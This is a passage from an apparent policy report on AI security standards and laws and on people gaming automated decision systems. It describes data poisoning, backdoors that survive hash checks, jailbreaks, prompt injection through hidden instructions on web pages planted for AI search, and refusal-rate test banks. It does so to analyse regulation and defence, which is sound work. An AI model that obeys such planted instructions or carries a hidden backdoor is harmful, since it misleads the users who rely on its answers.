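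The UK government published its voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025, intending it to become the basis of a global standard. ETSI, a European standards organisation, first turned it into a technical specification with 13 principles and 72 items, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*. In December 2025 ETSI adopted a European standard on the same subject, EN 304 223. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* reported in January 2026 that the British code would soon change to match it. The code remains voluntary, as Long, Blythe and colleagues (2026) note in *Cybersecurity 2026*.

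National standards bodies in Europe had until 30 September 2026 to endorse EN 304 223 and withdraw any conflicting standards. The standard does not give providers a presumption of compliance with the AI Act. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no associated directive or regulation.

ETSI's standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), uses "shall" for what an organisation must do to claim conformity and "should" for recommendations. The table lists the main provisions on manipulation that apply to developers.

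| Concern | Developers "shall" | Developers "should" |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data | Check and clean data, and repeat this when the model learns from feedback; document where public training data came from | Record the web address and the time of collection |
| Tampered models | Re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use; publish cryptographic hashes of components they supply | |
| Crafted inputs | Design systems to withstand adversarial attacks and unexpected inputs | Check that outputs do not give users unintended influence over the system |
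| Extraction | Limit attacks through the programming interface, for example by capping the rate of queries | Check whether outputs let users reconstruct the model or its training data |
| Testing | Put every release through a security assessment | Use independent testers; test again after major updates |

The record of public training data exists because developers cannot reliably prevent data poisoning. ETSI assumes that they will usually discover poisoned data after training, if at all. If someone reports that an attacker bought a domain and changed its pages, the developer can check whether it downloaded those pages before or after the purchase.

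A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the fingerprint. A buyer can therefore use it to check whether a downloaded model is the one the supplier released. But the fingerprint will still match if the supplier, or someone inside the company, planted a backdoor before computing it. Re-running evaluations is unlikely to reveal the backdoor either.

Developers must also manage the risk from functions their product does not need, such as image input in a product that reads only text. They must give an AI system no more permissions on other systems than its task requires, which limits the damage a successful prompt injection can do.

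The central requirement is that AI systems "withstand" adversarial attacks, but ETSI sets no numerical threshold for this. It warns that AI systems will carry a higher level of risk even after an organisation has applied controls, and it lets the organisations that run these systems consider cost and their own tolerance for risk. A developer that finds a threat it cannot resolve must tell those organisations, and they must tell their users. A company can therefore follow the standard and sell a product with a known weakness if it discloses the weakness, though this still gives buyers a good deal more than most software suppliers offer.

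### Legal credit for testing in Texas and Colorado

Texas tries to keep companies from being deterred from attacking their own AI systems by the risk of creating evidence against themselves. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits certain uses of AI. According to the law firm Wiley's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act Enacted*, a company is not liable for a violation it discovers through testing, including adversarial testing and red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately attack the system. A company can also be protected if it learns of the violation through feedback from others, or if it follows state guidelines or NIST's general framework for managing AI risks.

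According to Wiley and Baker Botts, another law firm, this defence depends on finding the violation rather than fixing it. The pressure to fix it comes from a separate rule, which requires the attorney general, who enforces the law, to notify a company and give it 60 days to fix the violation before taking action.

The defence is less useful than it seems, because the law prohibits little that a developer could do through carelessness. Most of the prohibitions listed by the law firm Benesch depend on intent. For example, nobody may develop a system "with the sole intent" of producing child sexual abuse material. A company whose image generator produces such material after a jailbreak had no such intent. It also has a separate defence if somebody else misused its system. Under the EU ban that took effect on 2 December 2026, the same company could be in breach if the output was foreseeable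 and its safeguards were inadequate.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which never took effect, would have given companies more reason to test. It would have required them to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, a duty they could breach unintentionally. Companies that found and cured a violation through adversarial testing would have had a defence if they otherwise followed a recognised risk framework. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes how the state repealed the act in May 2026, after industry pressure and a lawsuit by the AI company xAI, and dropped its requirements for risk management and impact assessments.

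The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. From 1 January 2027, developers must tell the businesses that use their tools about known limitations, known risks and when not to use them. None of these duties requires adversarial testing. A developer that knows hidden text in a CV can change the CV's ranking probably has to disclose that risk, but one that never checked has nothing to report, which gives developers a reason not to check.

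A company accused of breaking the new law usually gets 60 days to fix the violation, if the attorney general thinks it can be fixed. This right expires in 2030, and the attorney general can deny it to companies that broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The right does not depend on how the problem was found, so companies get no particular credit for testing.

People who receive an unfavourable decision can ask for human review, to the extent commercially reasonable. The reviewer must look at primary evidence and may not simply adopt the system's output. This review could catch errors that harm applicants, but it will rarely catch manipulation that helps them, since applicants have no reason to appeal against a loan approval. The law also excludes many of the systems that face constant attack, including spam filters and tools for cybersecurity, fraud prevention and identity verification.

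The start date is close, but enforcement is uncertain. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the attorney general's October draft of the detailed rules kept the 1 January 2027 start date and offered only a statement that the office would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". In xAI's case, a federal court has barred enforcement until 14 days after it rules on the company's request for an injunction, and the order also covers the replacement law. In October, Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was still suspended.

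### What frontier developers must publish

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. According to Mills, it requires them to disclose safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework, which must describe, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights from theft and tampering and how they use outsiders to assess whether their safeguards work.

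Resistance to jailbreaks matters under this law only if a failure could contribute to a catastrophe, defined as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The law does not specify how well safeguards must hold, but it penalises a large developer for failing to follow its own framework. This makes a published promise to test safeguards against attack enforceable, which gives cautious legal departments a reason to promise less.

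New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, works in much the same way. From 1 January 2027, large developers must publish their safety protocols and report any safety incident to the state within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred.

Published frameworks are useful only to the extent that readers can check them. California addressed this in September 2026 with SB 813, which sets up independent organisations to assess AI models. According to a California State Senate press release, the scheme is voluntary and starts on 1 January. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

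Congress may override some of these laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft that two House members presented in June. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Senate draft that would also override state AI laws, but would put a federal duty of care on AI companies and let the government block the release of unsafe models.

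### China's test banks and pass rates

Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require a company to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which has applied since 1 November 2025, sets out what to test and what score to reach. "GB/T" marks the standard as recommended, but a company that needs approval has little reason to ignore it.

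The provider builds its own banks of test questions. The main bank must contain at least 2,000 questions. The provider tests the service on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. Two other banks hold at least 500 questions each, one for questions the service should refuse and one for questions it should answer. The provider draws at least 300 from each. The service must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse. It must also refuse no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer, so it cannot pass by refusing everything.

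These figures are less exact than they look, because a service can pass or fail by chance. To pass, it may answer at most 15 of the 300 questions. If those questions are a random sample of all the questions it should refuse, a service with a true refusal rate of 93 per cent will still pass about one time in ten, and one that refuses exactly 95 per cent will fail more than four times in ten. A provider needs a true rate of about 97 per cent to be fairly sure of passing.

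The pass mark is also an average across all kinds of risk. The questions that a service should refuse cover 17 kinds, so an evenly spread sample contains about 18 questions on each. A service could answer 15 of the 18 questions on one kind of risk, refuse every other question and still pass.

The standard's main weakness against manipulation is that it sets minimum numbers of questions by subject, not by method of attack. A service can therefore pass without being tested on any disguised requests, and the pass rate doesn't account for users who keep trying. Providers are also expected to watch for malicious inputs, but the standard sets no pass rate for this.

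The check on training data has a similar problem. The provider must inspect at least 4,000 items by hand and find at least 96 per cent of them acceptable, so a sample of 4,000 may contain up to 160 bad items. That limit may be reasonable for offensive text scraped from the web, but a deliberate attack can stay well below it. Nelson and colleagues made a spam filter useless with messages that amounted to 1 per cent of its training mail. A sample of 4,000 would contain about 40 such messages, a quarter of the permitted number. The check would catch the attack only if an inspector recognised the messages as an attack and did not merely count them.

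### Masks, photographs and injected video

Tests of face recognition measure deliberate deception directly. In a presentation attack, someone shows the camera a false face, such as a printed photograph, a video on a phone or a silicone mask. The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3, revised in 2023, describes how to test for this. A laboratory sorts the fakes into "species" by method and material, and calculates an error rate for each one:

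APCER = attack presentations the detector accepts as genuine / all attack presentations of that species

APCER stands for attack presentation classification error rate. Reporting it separately for each species, or type of fake, prevents a low average from hiding a serious weakness. If a laboratory tries ten species 100 times each, and the detector stops every fake except 40 of the silicone masks, the average error rate is only 4 per cent, but the rate for silicone masks is 40 per cent.

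The laboratory also measures how often the detector rejects real people. Most detectors produce a score, and the maker chooses the score at which the system accepts a face as real. A stricter threshold stops more masks but also turns away more real customers. A pass mark for attacks therefore means little unless the rule also limits false rejections or the report at least states their rate.

ISO/IEC 30107-3 sets no pass mark, so the organisations that rely on it set their own. NIST's 2017 digital identity guidelines recommended that a system stop at least 90 per cent of attacks of each relevant type. A system that met this standard could allow ten failed attempts in a row instead of five. If attempts are independent, an attacker who gets past the detector one time in ten has a 65 per cent chance of doing so within ten tries, so a threshold per attempt also needs a limit on the number of attempts.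 The guidelines reduced this risk by allowing biometrics only in combination with a physical device, which the attacker would also need.

Suppose a laboratory presents one kind of mask to a detector 150 times and the detector stops it every time. If the mask actually worked one time in fifty, this result would still occur about 5 per cent of the time. The test can therefore rule out a success rate much above 2 per cent for the mask, but it cannot show that the rate is zero.

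Attackers also bypass the camera, using software that imitates a webcam to feed recorded or synthetic video into the identity check. ISO/IEC 30107-3 does not cover these injection attacks because the attacker presents nothing to the sensor, so a product with an excellent result under the standard may have no protection against them. A European technical specification, CEN/TS 18099, introduced tests for injection in 2024. NIST added controls against injected and forged media when it replaced its 2017 guidelines in 2025.

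### Approval of medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale, which lets it ask about a particular product's weaknesses. Since 2023, federal law has required makers of devices that contain software and can connect to the internet to show reasonable assurance that the devices are secure. Their applications must include a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale and a list of software components. The FDA can refuse to accept an application that lacks them.

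In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on devices that use AI. It lists data poisoning, model evasion, and model inversion or theft among the threats that makers should consider, and recommends that they explain their controls and provide test results. A maker of tumour-detection software, for example, would show who could alter the training scans or their labels, what happens when someone manipulates a scan before the software reads it, and whether repeated queries could reveal patients' data or let a competitor copy the model. Penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into the device, may show in part whether queries could expose the data or the model. Testing how the software handles manipulated scans requires attacks on the model itself.

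The guidance sets no minimum robust accuracy. Reviewers can instead ask whether the evidence fits how the software will be used, and can reasonably expect more from software that decides alone which scans a doctor sees than from software that gives a second opinion. The drawback of this flexibility is that makers learn whether their evidence is good enough only after they have done the work.

Approval before sale is also poorly suited to attacks that appear afterwards. The FDA partly addresses this with the predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes, as part of its application, how it intends to change the model later and how it will test each change. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application. It could retrain a model on newly discovered kinds of altered scans, for example, if the plan covered this.

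Other rules often leave medical devices to the FDA. Colorado's new law, for example, exempts FDA-regulated devices from most of its requirements, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes.

### What a fixed threshold gains and loses

With a fixed pass mark, a provider knows before launch what it has to achieve, and an authority can reject a product without arguing about the meaning of "appropriate". Under ETSI's standard, by contrast, two competent auditors could disagree about whether the same product withstands adversarial attacks, and neither would be clearly wrong.

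A drawback of test scores is that they do not change when attackers change their methods. Injected video, for example, made scores on tests for masks and photographs less useful without lowering them. A provider can also train its system on the kind of question it expects in the test, which raises the score but may not improve resistance to other questions. In China, providers can easily do this because they write the test questions themselves. Changing the test bank regularly reduces this problem but makes it harder to compare results from year to year.

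This matters more when attackers can easily invent new attacks. Making a new type of mask takes materials and some skill, and a laboratory can buy or build examples of most known types. Meeting a pass mark for each type is therefore decent evidence of resistance to masks, as long as attackers have to use the camera. Rewording a prompt takes almost no effort, so a language model's pass rate on a fixed list of prompts mainly shows that the provider has dealt with the prompts on that list.

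The more flexible techniques have a different weakness, because a provider can satisfy them without learning much about its system's risks. Colorado's law requires companies to disclose the risks they know about but not to search for others. Texas protects companies that search, but few of them need the protection. Legal credit for testing would probably have more effect under a broad duty to resist attack, because a company would then risk more by not looking for flaws than by finding one.

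Regulators could combine a numerical pass mark with a general duty. They could specify the tester's independence and access, the number of attempts, and a separate result for each type of attack, without prescribing the attacks themselves. A pass mark under those conditions would be harder to meet and more expensive to check than China's, and a product might fail next year with a score that would have passed this year. That seems to reflect the risk fairly for a product that people attack every day.

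## Gaming by the people a system judges, and how much to tell them

Loan applicants, job seekers and online sellers find out what a system rewards and adjust to it, just as a company can prepare its system for a test if it knows the questions. Economists call this Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Many lenders and public bodies respond by keeping their rules secret, but then people cannot find out why they were turned down or show that the decision was wrong. How much harm disclosure does depends on what people can change, how much money or effort the change takes, and whether it is a real improvement or a fake one.

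### What happens when applicants know the rule

Pupils from homes with many books tend to do well at school. If a school chose its pupils by counting the books at home, parents could fill an attic with books that nobody reads. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, described this kind of gaming as a game between two players. The decision-maker moves first and publishes a rule f, which gives +1 to people it accepts and −1 to people it rejects. A person with features x then picks the new features y that maximise

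f(y) − c(x, y)

where c(x, y) is the cost of changing from x to y. Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection on this scale, so a rejected person makes the change only if it costs less than 2. The decision-maker succeeds when the verdict on the changed features matches the correct verdict on the original ones, so a good rule has to allow in advance for the changes it will cause.

Suppose a lender accepts scores of 600 and above, a loan is worth €1,000 to every applicant, and each extra point costs €20. An applicant with 560 points pays €800 for the missing 40 and gains €200. An applicant with 550 would have to spend €1,000 and gain nothing, so they don't buy any points. Everyone from 551 to 599 pays to reach 600. If only people who originally scored at least 600 will repay, all these new loans are mistakes.

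The lender can keep these applicants out by raising the cutoff to 650, because nobody who starts below 601 would then find it worth paying for points. But applicants from 601 to 649, who would have repaid anyway, would have to spend up to €980 on points to get a loan, and an applicant with exactly 600 would give up.

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) calls this cost the social burden and defines it as the average amount deserving people would have to spend to be accepted, whether or not they spend it. The table gives the burden for three bars, assuming that creditworthy applicants' scores are spread evenly between 600 and 799.

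| Bar | Who pays to cross | Bad risks accepted | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 551 to 599 | 551 to 599 | €0 |
| 625 | 576 to 624 | 576 to 599 | €32.50 |
| 650 | 601 to 649 | None | €127.50 |

Raising the threshold by 25 points excludes about half of the bad risks at a cost of €32.50 per creditworthy applicant. Another 25 points excludes the rest but adds €95 to that cost.

Milli and colleagues proved that a lender cannot avoid this trade-off. Any bar that makes the lender more accurate than the one it would use if nobody gamed also increases the social burden. The proof assumes that looking like a better risk always takes more effort or money, while looking like a worse one takes none. The most accurate bar is also the most burdensome one worth considering, since a higher bar would increase the burden and reduce accuracy. Earlier research had mostly recommended the most accurate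 bar, but Milli and colleagues argue that a lender should often choose a lower one.

The burden also falls unevenly. If a point costs one applicant €40 instead of €20, perhaps because she cannot afford advice, she can buy at most 24 points. To reach the bar of 650, she needs an original score of 626, while an equally reliable applicant who pays €20 a point needs only 601. Milli and colleagues show that the gap between advantaged and disadvantaged groups grows as the institution becomes more accurate, and illustrate this with American credit scores.

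Finding the best rule is easy in the loan example because there is a single score and a fixed price per point. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for a wider class of costs, in which each position has a price that doesn't depend on how a person reached it. When they tested the method on review spam from a Brazilian social network, it beat a standard classifier even with little gaming and poor estimates of the spammers' costs. For costs in general, finding the best rule is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this to the more modest goal of finding a rule that no small change would improve. A lender that scores applicants on hundreds of features should therefore not expect an exact solution.

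### Faking and real improvement

Applicants who raise their scores often become better borrowers too, a possibility the loan example leaves out. Paying off debts, for instance, improves both an applicant's score and her finances. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) therefore ask how a decision-maker can reward useful effort when it sees only the results.

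Their main example is a teacher who grades a test and homework. A student can study, cheat on the test, or copy homework answers from the internet. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 marks each to the test and the homework, an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test alone, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework alone. If only the test counts, cheating raises the grade more than studying does. If test and homework each count for half, an hour of studying raises the grade by 2 and an hour of cheating or copying by only 1.5. Studying raises the grade the most whenever the test's weight is between one third and two thirds.

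This stops working if cheating and copying become too easy. If each adds 5 marks an hour, a student who spends half an hour on each gains 2.5 marks on both pieces of work, which beats studying under any weighting. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove more generally that a decision-maker can bring about the effort it wants only if people cannot do better on the measured features by switching to effort it does not want. If any rule that never penalises someone for doing better on a feature can bring about that effort, a weighted sum can too.

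A lender can discourage gaming by choosing features that all improve when an applicant's finances improve, but that an applicant can fake only one at a time. Paying off a credit card lowers the balance for many months and keeps the payment record clean, whereas borrowing from a friend for a week lowers the balance on only one reporting date. A lender that looks at a year of balances therefore gives applicants more reason to pay off the card. Using only features that people cannot influence would also prevent gaming, but it would remove any reason to improve.

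Rules can also encourage behaviour that is neither gaming nor improvement. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite Virginia Eubanks's concern about a child-welfare tool that counts a family's past use of public services. Parents who know this may avoid food aid for fear of being labelled high-risk.

These models mostly assume that people know the rule and respond to it perfectly. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) relaxes the first assumption by studying people who only partly understand the rule or how one feature affects another. Finding out whether real people respond in anything like the predicted way requires experiments.

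### An experiment with phone users in Kenya

Lending apps in Kenya score applicants by how they use their phones, and their customers have learned to game them. One fraudster used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's approvals for several months, then took $30,000 in a day. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, built a similar app and recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Because financial regulations did not allow the researchers to make loans, the app paid participants according to its prediction of a characteristic such as income or intelligence, which the researchers had measured in a survey.

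In some weeks, participants received a flat payment so that the researchers could see how they normally used their phones. In others, the app paid them for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call. The researchers used the responses to estimate how hard each behaviour was to change. In their model, the cost of changing a behaviour grows with the square of the change, so a person who earns β for each action will perform β/c more of them, where c measures the difficulty. They estimated c at 0.035 for sending a text and 0.48 for making a call, in US cents. A reward of half a cent per action should produce about 14 extra texts a week but only one extra call.

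A standard method chooses a formula that fits people's normal behaviour. The researchers' "strategy-robust" method fits the behaviour that the formula itself will cause. With one behaviour, it chooses α and β to minimise the average of

(y − α − β(x + β/c))²

where y is the payment the person should get, x is the person's normal behaviour and β/c is the expected manipulation. Both methods could use at most three behaviours. To predict income, the standard formula deducted 0.40 cents for each text sent and added 0.07 for each text received and 0.63 for each call made. The robust formula still relied on calls, but it cut the deduction for texts sent to about a quarter and replaced texts received with texts in the evening, which are harder to manipulate.

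In the last phase, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the two formulas. They told some participants how their formula worked and others only what the app was trying to guess. To make the formulas understandable, they stated amounts per ten texts instead of per text, because people in focus groups had trouble with decimals, and included sliders in the app that showed what different behaviour would earn (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight 2026, online appendix).

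Across all the characteristics, the typical error in payments was $3.78 when the standard formula was secret and $4.64 when participants knew it, an increase of 23 per cent. The robust formula had an error of $4.13 when participants knew it, 9.3 per cent above the secret standard formula. Switching formulas therefore removed more than half of the error that disclosure added. For income alone, the difference between the two disclosed formulas was too small to distinguish from chance.

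Secrecy hindered gaming, at least in the short run. Participants who did not know the formula often guessed wrong, and only 38.5 per cent of the measured changes in their behaviour went in the direction the formula rewarded, compared with 75.4 per cent among those who knew it.

The experiment is good evidence that a decision-maker can prepare for disclosure, but the percentages may not carry over to other systems. Phone use explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in income, so even the best formula predicted income poorly. Weekly payments were similar in size to a typical Kenyan app loan, about $5, and people would try much harder to get a mortgage. A bank would also need to know what its own applicants can fake. The researchers tested whether asking people to estimate this could replace an experiment, but the estimates correlated only weakly (0.30) with the difficulty of faking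 that the experiment had measured.

Companies usually combine secrecy with regular retraining, but this can fail badly. In a simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, a standard formula had an error of 0.25 on its training data and 4,198 once people responded to it. Retraining on the manipulated data reduced the error to 1,491, but the next round raised it to 4,215, and the process never settled. The robust formula had an error of 6.86. The researchers chose a case in which manipulation does a lot of damage, but the results show why a good score on past data is weak evidence of future accuracy when people have a reason to change their behaviour.

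### Whether disclosure leads to gaming

Public authorities often take it for granted that people will game a system if they know how it works. The US tax authority keeps secret the formula it uses to choose tax returns for audit and the score it gives each taxpayer. American freedom-of-information law lets agencies withhold law-enforcement guidelines if disclosure could reasonably be expected to risk circumvention of the law.

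There is evidence for this concern. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the Kenyan paper, cites research on Colombia, where local officials learned the formula that decided who could receive social benefits. The manipulation that followed amounted to 7 per cent of the national health and social security budget. The paper also cites a study in which a census question about flat-screen televisions led people to underreport owning one by 16 per cent in a later survey. There is also a theoretical case for secrecy. *AI in Action* (Waizmann, 2025) models a firm whose algorithm learns from customers who adapt to it, and finds that the firm earns more in the long run if customers cannot see what data the algorithm uses.

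Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) recognise that gaming can increase people's autonomy, but they warn that it often makes a system less accurate and wastes effort on both sides. Some groups are less able or willing to game than others, so gaming and the measures against it can both be unfair.

Cofone and Strandburg argue in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019) that institutions exaggerate the threat of gaming. They say harmful gaming requires three conditions. The system must use features that are only loosely connected to what the decision-maker cares about, people must be able to change those features and find it worthwhile to do so, and they must understand how the system combines them. Many features fail the second condition. If an employer's software scores tall candidates higher for a job stocking shelves, a short candidate who learns this cannot make herself taller, but she can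 point out that short people are better at stocking the lower shelves.

They also point out that disclosure can be partial. An institution can usually reveal which outcome its system predicts, because people cannot change that choice. If a parole system predicts rearrest as a substitute for violent crime, knowing this does not help prisoners cheat, but it lets the public object that rearrest also depends on where the police patrol. Institutions can often reveal their data sources and show people their own records too, since few people can alter a credit bureau's database, but the features and their weights are more sensitive.

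Even there, faking may not be worthwhile. Cofone and Strandburg imagine a drug-courier detection system that flags last-minute plane tickets bought with cash. A courier could book two weeks ahead by credit card, but would then leave a trail of records and might not know the delivery date that early. The feature keeps much of its value after disclosure because it is closely tied to how smugglers work.

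Their argument is weaker where it relies on complexity. They say that systems with many features are hard to game because people would have to coordinate many changes. This is true for someone who applies once, but less so for an advice company that sees thousands of decisions, or for anyone who can submit test applications, as Lowd and Meek's spammer did with emails. Complexity also gives no protection if a company tells each person, in simple terms, which change would have reversed the decision.

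Secrecy has the same weakness and is also unfair. Hardt and colleagues note that outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions, as the Kenyan fraudster did. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works. The applicants least likely to know are then honest people with no connections.

Institutions may also want secrecy for other reasons. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that concerns about gaming and trade secrets can mask self-serving behaviour. Strandburg told NYU Law that the gaming argument sometimes seemed to be "used as an excuse" to avoid debating trade secrecy. A company that built its system on cheap, easily faked features can cite the risk of gaming as its reason for revealing nothing, even though it could have paid for better features.

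van den Boom, in *The right to game AI-systems*, goes further and proposes recognising gaming as a legitimate way to resist decisions about insurance, health and welfare. This is easiest to accept when a person corrects an error in the system's view of her. It is much harder to accept when places are limited and a successful gamer takes one from somebody who needed it more. On the whole, Cofone and Strandburg have the better argument: the Colombian case shows that disclosure can be expensive, but it supports withholding or replacing particular features, not keeping whole systems secret.

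### What EU law lets companies withhold

EU law mostly takes this selective approach. The platform-to-business regulation of 2019 requires online marketplaces and search engines to publish the main parameters that determine their rankings. Under Article 5(6), they need not disclose their algorithms, or any information that "with reasonable certainty" would enable people to deceive or harm consumers by manipulating search results. This test is stricter than the American one, which requires only a reasonably expected risk. A hotel-booking site has to disclose that guest ratings and cancellation rates affect a hotel's position, but it can withhold how it detects fake ratings.

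In November 2025 the Commission proposed repealing the regulation, mainly because newer laws overlap with much of it. Article 5(6) applies until a repeal takes effect, so a platform should check the proposal's status before relying on that article.

Credit scoring falls under the General Data Protection Regulation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the EU's Court of Justice decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment found her credit too weak. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. The Court suggested that the scoring company could instead show her how far different data would have changed the result.

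A scoring company cannot refuse an explanation just by calling its method a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. The Court also rejected national rules that always deny access when a trade secret is at stake.

The kind of explanation the Court suggested is also the most useful for gaming. A customer who learns that she would have passed with a lower card balance knows what to change without understanding the formula. One explanation shows only what mattered in her case, but a website that collects thousands of them could reconstruct much of the rule. Lenders subject to the ruling should therefore assume that applicants will eventually learn which features matter, and choose features that remain reliable once applicants know about them.

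The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to state the main parameters of their recommender systems, which choose what users see. Once designated by the Commission, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess risks, such as those to elections, public health and fundamental rights. Article 34 requires them to consider how intentional manipulation of the service, including fake accounts and automated activity, affects those risks, and Article 35 requires them to take reasonable measures in response.

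In December 2024 the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok over these duties, after concerns that coordinated accounts had manipulated its recommendations before Romania's presidential election. Because a published risk assessment could help manipulators, the Act also lets a platform leave out of the public version any information that would create significant security vulnerabilities. The platform must still give the Commission the full version and explain the cuts.

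Both the Court and the Digital Services Act send sensitive details to an authority instead of keeping them from everyone. This is better than letting the company decide alone, but it helps only if the authority's staff can judge whether a claimed danger is real.

### Rules against the gaming itself

Lawmakers can also forbid people to game a system. They mostly do this where gaming involves a lie that misleads other people as well as the software.

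Fake reviews are the clearest case. EU consumer law has prohibited traders from submitting or commissioning them since May 2022. A US Federal Trade Commission rule in force since October 2024 bans businesses from creating, buying or selling fake reviews, including AI-written ones, and from buying fake followers or views to exaggerate their influence. In Britain, a similar ban has applied since April 2025, and websites that publish reviews must take reasonable steps to prevent and remove fake ones. A restaurant may still improve its food to get better reviews, so these laws distinguish improvement from gaming much as Kleinberg and Raghavan do.

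Spoofing is the equivalent in financial markets. A trader who wants to sell at a higher price places large buy orders, which trading algorithms treat as a sign of demand. When the price rises, the trader sells and cancels the buy orders. The US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 banned placing bids or offers with the intent to cancel them before execution, and in 2015 a jury convicted the trader Michael Coscia in the first criminal case under that ban. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation covers orders that give false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. Honest traders often cancel orders too, so prosecutors have to show what the trader intended, usually from a pattern of orders.

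China regulates the companies that run rankings as well as those that try to influence them. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, forbid providers from using algorithms to create fake accounts, likes or comments, or to manipulate search rankings and lists of trending topics. China's competition law prohibits merchants from using fake sales and reviews to mislead customers. The rules for providers address the danger that a company may distort its own rankings, which research on gaming mostly ignores.

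Bans work best against organised businesses that leave records, such as sellers of fake reviews. They do little about an individual applicant who exaggerates her income, because checking it costs less than suing her.

Regulators may also investigate platforms' own measures against gaming. Google demotes pages that outside companies place on well-known websites to benefit from those sites' reputation. In November 2025 the Commission opened an investigation into whether this policy treats news publishers fairly, since some earn money from such pages. A platform therefore needs evidence that a measure catches manipulation and not just content that competes with its own business.

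### Content planted for AI search

AI search tools combine web pages into one answer, which makes planting content more rewarding. A company gains little from ranking tenth in a list of links, but if its planted "independent comparison" shapes the answer, its product may be the only one the user hears about. The user also sees less of the evidence that might have raised suspicion.

The EU's platform-to-business regulation and Digital Services Act predate these products, but parts of them still apply. A designated search engine that adds AI answers to its results must assess the whole service for intentional manipulation. In March 2024 the Commission asked Google and Microsoft's Bing, among others, how they were reducing risks from generative AI, including automated manipulation that could mislead voters. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function for the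 six months to September 2025, far above the Act's threshold for designation.

In October 2025, Britain's competition authority gave Google a special status in search, covering its AI answers, that allows the authority to impose rules of conduct on the company. In January 2026, the authority proposed requiring Google to rank results fairly, including in AI answers, and to be more open with businesses about how it does so. This creates the same difficulty as disclosing a credit score, because a business that learns why an AI answer left it out can use that information to plant content designed to get it included.

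Bans on fake reviews apply whether a person or a language model reads the review. They do not clearly cover a page where a company praises its own product under its own name, even if the company wrote the page mainly for AI tools to find. If the page also contains hidden instructions to the model, it is a prompt injection attack, and better disclosure rules will not stop it.

### Choosing what to disclose

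A provider can turn Cofone and Strandburg's analysis into a procedure and use the cost model to put numbers on it.

1. List separately what the system predicts, where its data come from, which features it uses, how much each one counts and where the threshold lies. Disclose the prediction target and data sources unless there is a specific reason not to, and let people check their own records.

2. For each feature, ask whether the people it describes can change it before the decision. If they cannot, disclose it. People may object to the feature, but they cannot game it.

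3. If they can change it, ask whether the change would make them better candidates. Paying bills on time does, so a lender should tell applicants that it counts. A feature that discourages something useful, such as applying for food aid, needs replacing whether or not the provider discloses it.

4. For the remaining features, compare the cost of a convincing fake with what the decision is worth. In the loan example, a feature worth 30 points is not worth faking for more than €1,000, and €600 would buy the same points at the usual price. Use the cost to the people who can fake it most cheaply. In Kenya, people at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found manipulation twice as easy as those at the 10th.

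5. If faking is cheap, try to fix the feature before hiding it. The provider can verify it with payslips, measure it over a year instead of a day, or give it less weight. If it has to stay as it is, the provider can withhold its exact weight and the methods for detecting fakes, but should record why and be ready to show the details to an authority or court.

6. Test the features together, because several harmless disclosures can add up to a cheap way across the threshold. A few people who receive the planned explanation and a small reward for passing can show whether such a way exists.

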